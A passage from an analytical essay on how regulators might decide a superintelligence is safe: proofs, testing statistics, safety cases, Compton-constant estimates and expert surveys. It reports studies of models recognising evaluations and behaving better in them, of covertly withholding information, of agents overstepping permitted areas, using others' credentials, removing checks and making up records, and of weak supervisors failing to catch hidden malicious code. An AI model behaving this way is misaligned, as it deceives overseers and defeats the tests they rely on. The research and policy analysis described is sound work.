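
Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" in a weaker sense than a literal reading of PauseAI's proposal, because they also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. A limit of one in a million would satisfy the 1 percent threshold in the earlier example, but not a demand for zero risk.

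Proofs could also help with the treaty PauseAI wants. A Chinese inspector could check an American company's proof without trusting the company, much as inspectors check compliance with nuclear treaties. The inspector would still need to know that the proof is about the system the company runs.

### ARIA's programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what the AI proposes before it takes effect. In an April 2025 copy of the programme's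 page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still aimed at "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

In late 2025, ARIA changed its plan, cancelling a competition for a team to develop specialised AI and moving the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the required abilities. ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems controlled by AI. It had wanted these projects to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than the general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but by then it considered that assumption false.

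Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Eight projects with £22 million in funding are trying to use AI to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. A further call for proposals, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, would have an outside team attack each verified system, which is sensible because a proof can leave out so much.

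This could make it harder for an AI to break out of its restrictions or into other people's computers, but proving that a frontier model is safe is a different goal. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Arguments that proof is impossible

Some writers argue that better tools won't help, because a proof of safety is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could make it wrong by writing a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops".

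Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case which ones have it. Never harming a human is such a behaviour, provided that someone can define it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this reasoning to superintelligence:

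1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out a fixed action that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. A checker that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore also solve the halting problem.
5. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, no such checker exists.

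They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Containing it would require the impossible checker, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee containment.

Each step of the proof is sound, but the checker has to do much more than a condition for ending the halt would require. It must give the right answer about every possible program, and Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that a harmless program must always be allowed to act. An agency that decides whether to end a halt could refuse every system that comes without a safety proof. It would turn away some harmless systems, but the halting problem would not prevent it from working this way. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting problem does not rule out a method that gives correct answers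 for some programs. For example, a simple method works for the two-neuron network. Engineers can likewise choose to build only systems that they can prove things about.

It can be possible to prove things about a system even if it can run any program. An operating system based on seL4 is an example. Researchers have proved that its core stops one program from altering another's memory without permission, and the proof covers malicious programs and programs nobody has written yet.

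Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgment about what provable systems could achieve, and no theorem about computation establishes it.

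The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which concludes that people could not prove an advanced AI safe even if they managed to build a safe one. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic AGI would stay close to its original goal. Goertzel adds that physicists may revise the laws such a proof would rely on. These doubts deserve weight, but they are expert intuitions about how hard a proof would be, and they don't support a conclusion as strong as Yampolskiy's. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the point about physics, which is that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and a specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions.

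### The missing specification

Yampolskiy also quotes a more serious objection, that hard guarantees are impossible for systems that interact with unpredictable and unknown environments. A proof applies to a world model, and the real world may differ from it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a specification that provably holds in the model will hold in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

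(1 − ε)^n.

With an error rate of one in a million, the proof guarantees only about a 37 percent probability of safety after a million steps. To guarantee 99 percent, the error rate would have to be about one in a hundred million. The true probability may be higher, since many errors do no harm, but the proof does not show how much higher.

They reply that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over a company's private judgment. They also argue that an accurate world model must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated plans to take over the world. But an AI only needs to understand one route to catastrophe well enough to follow it, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. The AI's model might also be unreadable to the people who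 would have to rely on the proof.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible reactions and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, no message is provably safe, because some reader might respond with violence. But a persuasive AI might produce the unlikely reactions that a smaller set leaves out.

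Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to decide what to prove. Formal methods prove that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification" (ARIA's cybersecurity call, 2026), but nobody has written a specification of "does not harm humanity". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Suppose an AI finds a cheap new source of energy that makes a billion people richer and puts millions of miners out of work. Some people would call that harm, and a mathematician cannot settle whether they are right.

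A measurable substitute may fail when a powerful system optimises for it. If a specification defined harm as a rise in recorded deaths, an AI could satisfy it by preventing officials from recording deaths. This is an example of Goodhart's law, cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A more capable system needs a more precise specification.

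Tegmark and Omohundro give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex requirement, then turn to ones that are easier to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password. Other candidates in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* are a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computer chips with a remote off switch. Each of these would close one route to disaster, and a developer might one day prove a long list of them. But until researchers can specify harm as a whole, somebody would have to judge whether the list was complete, so even a literal demand for proof depends partly on judgment.

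### When AI writes the proofs

When Tegmark and Omohundro made their proposal, they reported that in 2020 an OpenAI system could prove 56.5 percent of the theorems in Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, and that a Meta system reached 82.6 percent two years later. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, and some have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer can check.

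This addresses a traditional weakness of formal verification, the enormous amount of expert work that proofs for large programs require. It could make verified operating systems and firewalls cheap enough for wide use. Another benefit, Dalrymple pointed out in ARIA's 2025 interview, is that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. An AI can learn to pass tests without solving the underlying problem, but a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training provers only on mathematics and computer science, so that the provers know little about the outside world. A halt on general-purpose models could exempt such systems.

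Making proofs easier to produce does much less to solve the specification problem. Ammann writes that trust then depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit carefully. AI could help here too, by criticising a draft specification or looking for situations in which two drafts give different verdicts, so that the people writing the specification could choose between them. It might well find the loophole about recorded deaths before anyone relied on the rule. But while a simple program can check a proof even from an untrustworthy AI, no program can check that an AI's draft captures what people mean by harm.

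## Tests, failure statistics and safety cases

Airlines and hospitals rely on machines that nobody has mathematically proved safe. Engineers test them, count their failures and argue that the remaining risk is low enough. They don't need a complete specification of harm, because a tester can often recognise a failure that nobody thought to describe beforehand. Testing can't guarantee safety, because it never brings the risk to zero, but it might meet a milder standard, such as safety beyond reasonable doubt.

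### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n trials without a failure want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

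(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a machine completes n trials without a failure, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that it fails in less than 3/n of uses, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. A bound of one in a million requires about three million trials. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

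The 95 percent figure means that a machine that fails more often than the bound would pass such a test less than one time in 20. The probability that this machine is safe also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

A short conversation with a chatbot takes seconds, and a company can run many copies at once, so it can run three million trials. If each trial is a task that takes a day, 10,000 copies need 300 days to finish three million. Popular products also need very low failure rates. The table assumes an imaginary product with a billion uses a day.

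| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3.65 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 36.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 365,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 365 |

If even one failure a year would be too many, the company needs about 1.1 trillion clean trials.

### Two papers from 1993

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing would take to show that a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy of the system, and 114 years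 with 10,000 copies tested side by side.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the majority answer is used. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in 100 million. But earlier experiments had found that separate teams tend to err on the same difficult inputs. To confirm that the failures are independent, engineers would need about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Two AI models trained on much the same text could also fail on the same inputs.

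Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should expect after a clean record. Suppose the person starts out with no idea how reliable the system is and considers every value of p equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next m trials also go well is

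(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is about one half. A thousand clean trials therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be clean. Someone who needs a system to work a billion times must test it about a billion times, or have good reasons to trust it before testing starts.

Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and the safety record of modern jets suggests they are right to. They combine tests with design inspections, rules for how engineers write the software, and experience with similar aircraft. Evidence other than tests is much harder to get for a frontier model, because researchers understand only parts of its inner workings and each generation can do things the last one could not. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests than aircraft makers do, though tests are also less reliable for AI.

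### Why a clean record is weaker evidence for AI

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) concedes that developers have to rely on proxies because they cannot put a model in every possible environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) had already described a case where a proxy fell short. During limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for a long time, staff observed "novel failures" that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access. Developers can learn from failures in this way as long as the first failure of each kind is small enough to survive.

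A model's surroundings also affect how often it fails. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 runs in which AI agents could cause effects outside their permitted area. Researchers varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the rules and the opportunity to do something unsafe. The unwanted effects appeared only when the rules were weakened and the agents had an opportunity, and they disappeared when the researchers restored the rules. Most studies report a single rate that mixes the agent's tendency to overstep with the chance that its surroundings let it. Suppose an agent tries to overstep in one task out of 100 and the test environment blocks 99 of every 100 attempts. Testers who count only successful attempts would see a rate of one in 10,000, but the rate would be one in 100 in an office that blocks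 nothing.

Users also don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model explain how to build a weapon, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it.

Most importantly, nobody can collect failure statistics on the catastrophe that campaigners fear. Crash investigators have thousands of accidents to study, but a single loss of control over a superintelligence could be permanent. Testers have to count milder events instead, such as attempts to escape a restricted environment, and then estimate without data how many of these would lead to a catastrophe in a more capable system.

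### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. When a test was compared with a real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the test the higher rating 83 percent of the time. The figure for people was 92 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

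A model can look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deceiving its users. Covert misbehaviour, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases across 26 tests. But they also showed experimentally that models misbehave less when their reasoning treats the situation as a test, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

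The most detailed comparison with real use gave the opposite result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six models at OpenAI respect a warning they meet during a long task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, the models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. They also did so, mistakenly, in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

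The models' success depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. When they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect the warning, they did so in 61.3 percent of attempts. When they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, they respected the warning in only 22.8 percent, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen then told models directly that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Telling them the correct aim raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

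The match between tests and real cases is only approximate, as Infobae notes, and six models from one company are a small sample. The tests still helped rank models, since OpenAI found that models with better test results tended to do better in real work too. But a regulator deciding whether to end a halt needs the actual failure rate.

If recognition were the only problem, more testing could partly make up for it. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and assume the worst, that it always behaves well in those. Only n(1 − a) trials then count, and the bound becomes

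p ≈ 3/(n(1 − a)).

At the recognition rates Hsu and Arnesen measured, testers would need between 2.3 and 6.1 times as many trials. The true share of tests that models recognise may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. As that share approaches 1, the number of trials needed grows without limit. OpenAI reports that newer models notice inconsistencies in a test environment more easily, so they may recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier models.

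OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search other models for faults. Infobae reports that these auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that slowed them down and making up records. Such a search can expose faults that random tests would miss, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails. If the agents find nothing, the model may have no faults, or the agents may have missed them.

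### Safety cases

No single test can prove that a system is safe, so engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. Someone therefore has to decide which risks are acceptable before anyone can judge the case.

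Consider a company that wants to sell an AI tutor to schools, where parents worry that pupils will use it to break into the school's records. The safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The tutor will not enable a pupil to break into the records.
- **Argument:** A break-in requires the pupil to find a weakness in the software and write code that exploits it. The tutor can't write such code, and pupils can't write it on their own.
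- **Evidence:** Security experts gave the tutor 300 tasks of this kind, and it failed them all. By the rule of three, it succeeds at less than 1 percent of such tasks.

The weakest step is concluding that the tutor can't do something because it failed in tests. Pupils might find a better way to phrase the request, or the tutor might not have tried its best. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent sure that the tasks resemble a real break-in and 80 percent sure that the experts got the best out of the tutor. The probability that both are true is at most 80 percent and could be as low as 70. Running three million tasks instead of 300 would give a much tighter bound on the failure rate, but the reviewers should still be no more than 80 percent sure that both assumptions hold.

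A safety case at least makes this doubt visible to outsiders. The school could hire its own experts to try for a month, which would help much more than another million tasks of the old kind.

### Incapable or trustworthy

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make into four types. The tutor's case is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries or someone asks it to. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the model could do the harm but won't. A deference argument is meant for much more powerful systems and relies on AI advisers credible enough for people to accept their judgment. In the fourth type, the developer argues that restraints around a model would stop it from causing harm, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated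 AI Research* (2026), there is no known demonstrated safety case of this type.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to turn such arguments into documents that developers can use. Feakins and colleagues list a research agenda, a template for showing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, and sketches of other cases. To use the cyber template, a developer first describes how an attacker could cause harm with the model. The developer then chooses test tasks to represent each kind of attack, decides what tools and how much time the model gets, and connects the results to the main claim. A reviewer can then object to a particular step, for example by arguing that the tasks are easier than a real attack.

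One of the institute's sketches, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, outlines a trustworthiness argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The case depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent does not become much less honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. The second claim looks the most doubtful, because an agent far more capable than its judges might win with a false answer that none of them can see through.

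Inability arguments are the easiest to make, because a test can show fairly directly that a model is nowhere near a dangerous ability, but they are also the first to fail as models improve. Some already no longer work for Anthropic's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6*, in February 2026, that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out a dangerous level of autonomous AI research and relied on a survey of its employees instead. By July, he was complaining in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. He thinks judgment has replaced the tests.

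A model that scores full marks on a test may still be unable to do a researcher's job, since real research is longer and messier. Staff who use the model every day are well placed to notice what it can't do. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and they can't show a regulator their impressions as they could a failed test.

Once a model is capable of causing the harm in question, its developer has to show that it can be trusted not to. Most of the evidence for that is good behaviour in tests. Evaluation awareness makes this evidence doubtful, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

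### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) set out what the company could show about a new frontier model. A system card is a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that the developer publishes when it releases the model. The table gives the main risk judgments.

| Risk | Judgment | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats the model as capable | Extra biological safeguards are in place |
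| Help with novel weapons of this kind | Not capable at the level of concern | It shares several weaknesses that ruled out an earlier model |
| Faster AI research | Far from replacing research staff | No sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI |
| New methods of cyberattack | No sign that it can develop them | It matches or beats two earlier models on all the reported cyber tests |
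| Catastrophe from misalignment (unintended aims) | Low | The company's Risk Report of August 2026 |

Three of the five judgments are inability arguments, and each could fail with the next model. The inability argument in the first row has already failed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, but adds that the company's alignment testing "still has limits". Under the rule of three, for example, even if a model got through 3,000 scenarios without failure, testers could only conclude that it fails in less than one in 1,000 similar situations. When Anthropic tested the model as a programming and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

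Among these documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a full safety case. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the latter claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of the training that the models actually received, and Anthropic's alignment tests.

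Taken separately, the four lines justify only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons, an assumption Butler and Finelli questioned for separately written programs. Evaluation awareness could undermine both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models, if those models behaved well partly because they recognised the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but can hardly count as independent, since Claude is the company's own model.

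Anthropic's overall judgment has also become less favourable. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk. By 1 September the level was "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that recent incidents had increased the company's uncertainty. Anthropic deserves credit for revising the judgment in public, but a regulator could not compare "low" with the 1 percent limit in the earlier example, because it is not a number. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced as the most powerful model in the world. The new model needed its own assessment.

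### OpenAI's guidelines

Six days after the release of Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that these can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

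To address the problems described above, developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which training must stop under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, and human reviewers would lose a useful source of evidence. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

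The recommendations Mowshowitz summarises in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also include letting staff record their objections before a run and requiring approval from the head of research for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He considers the list far better than current practice but doesn't think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A developer can follow every item and still have no argument that the items together are enough. Mowshowitz would also like more people to have a veto, including the company's board.

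OpenAI has since introduced safety cases into its own procedures, as it reported in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In the same document, it says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. Twelve days later, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. It suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. A leading developer thus accepts in principle that companies like itself should bear the burden of proof, while admitting that it can't yet make the trustworthiness argument in full.

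### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, who with Omohundro called for mathematical proof, has also made a less demanding proposal. In May 2025, he urged AI companies to calculate, before building a superintelligence, the probability that they would lose control of it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he co-wrote, names this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a story that the paper calls apocryphal, Compton supported the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, because he and his colleagues had estimated a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that it would set fire to the atmosphere.

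The Compton constant for superintelligence is the p in the earlier formulas. A company that could show p was below the agreed limit, such as the 1 percent in the earlier example, would have met its standard of proof. Several companies could also calculate p separately and compare their results.

The paper studies how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games, including one in which a supervisor looks for malicious code that its opponent has hidden. They used the results to estimate what happens when a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises the next. Oversight succeeded between 9 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the game, when the gap between supervisor and supervised model was 400 Elo points. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about ten times as many points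 as the opponent. The success rate fell as the gap grew.

Those figures are not estimates of the Compton constant for a real superintelligence, which would not be playing one of these games. The researchers present their work as a step towards such an estimate. They also point out that people may take the gamble more than once. If a failure at any attempt would be permanent, and attempts occur at intervals of τ, the probability of still having control after a time t is

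(1 − p)^(t/τ).

If each attempt carries a 1 percent risk of failure, the chance that none fails is about 90 percent after ten attempts and about even after 70. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over ten attempts, a developer would need a Compton constant of about 0.1 percent.

In Compton's case, physicists on the bomb project could calculate how much energy burning air would release and how quickly it would lose that energy as radiation. They had to make assumptions, but they knew the relevant laws well. No comparable laws exist for the behaviour of an AI system more capable than any that exists today.

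A calculated risk may also be wrong because the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable*. If an argument is sound with probability s, the total risk is

s × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − s) × (risk if it is not).

Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The total risk is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. The company can't lower the total much without making a serious mistake less likely, however precise its calculation is.

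For this reason, a high Compton constant would be more informative than a low one. If a company calculated 50 percent and had overestimated the risk tenfold, the true figure would still be 5 percent, well above the limit in the example. A result of 0.01 percent would justify going ahead only if people had very good reasons to trust the model used to calculate it, and they can't get those by testing how often it correctly predicts loss of control.

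## Scientific consensus and public consent as the test

If nobody can prove that a system is safe or calculate its risk reliably, a government can still ask specialists what they think. The Statement on Superintelligence takes this approach and also requires strong public buy-in. To apply its condition of "broad scientific consensus", an official would need to know which scientists count, what they must agree on, how to measure their agreement and what share is enough, none of which the statement specifies.

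### Whom to ask, and what

Researchers who build AI know how the technology works, but many work on things like image classifiers and have never studied loss of control. People who do study it often chose the subject because it worries them. A survey's result therefore depends heavily on whom it includes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts. Participants needed two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or at least three substantive research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. This is a reasonable way to find knowledgeable people, but it would be easy to exploit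 if the result could end a halt, because a company or campaign group could encourage its own people to sign up.

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016, instead invites researchers who have recently published at leading venues. It collected the answers for its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

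AI Impacts had written to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent of the recipients replied. In principle, the share of all invited researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance could therefore be anywhere between about 5 and 95 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Their views probably don't differ that much from the respondents', but anyone who disliked the result could cite the missing replies to dispute it. Portfolio adds that staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

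Small changes in wording also matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 38 to 51 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In the newer survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the year was 2098.

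Researchers at University College London object to asking for probabilities, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent. About 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, since a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But a government that relied on this survey would get a much more reassuring picture than one that relied on AI Impacts' survey.

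More recent surveys are smaller. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that, before 2050, advanced AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make any estimate. Officials would have to decide how to count such abstentions. The often-quoted 97 percent consensus on climate change comes from a 2013 review of nearly 12,000 papers and leaves out the two-thirds whose abstracts took no position.

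In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* also reports that 5.9 percent thought superintelligence already existed. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers may not agree on whether anyone has built what the statement would prohibit.

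None of these surveys asked whether people will develop superintelligence safely and controllably, but the AI Impacts figures allow a rough estimate of how many respondents would have agreed. Someone who sees a 25 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad can hardly agree that development will be safe, so at most 74 percent of respondents could have agreed. If a 10 percent chance is also too high, the maximum falls to 49 percent. Some respondents might change their minds about a particular project with good safeguards, but in December 2024 there was no broad consensus on safety.

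### Expert panels

A panel can discuss the evidence and give reasons, which a survey can't. The closest existing model is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the experts wrote that specialists disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. A second edition followed in February 2026.

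The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over US opposition. They are to publish a yearly summary of evidence relevant to policy, without prescribing what the policy should be.

Neither group has the task of declaring a technology safe, so governments would have to give either one a new mandate and a voting rule. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single member could keep the prohibition in force. A simple majority could decide the matter by 21 votes to 19, but that would not be a consensus. Choosing the members would also become a political fight. Companies might object to Bengio as chairman, for example, because he already supported the prohibition by signing the Statement on Superintelligence.

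Signatures are an even poorer measure, because a petition counts only the people who agree with it. The statement's supporters do include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, as the Center for AI Safety points out, which shows that the worry is respectable.

### Agreeing before the machine exists

Scientists have sometimes agreed on a machine's safety before anyone switched it on. Before the European laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that particle collisions would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the stars with more energy for billions of years, and almost all their colleagues found this convincing.

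No such natural experiment exists for superintelligence, so researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Dean Ball, an American policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, said in an exchange reproduced by thezvi that he didn't understand how existing research could proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. A prohibition on superintelligence alone would leave researchers many systems to study, so agreement could grow as they learned to control each generation.

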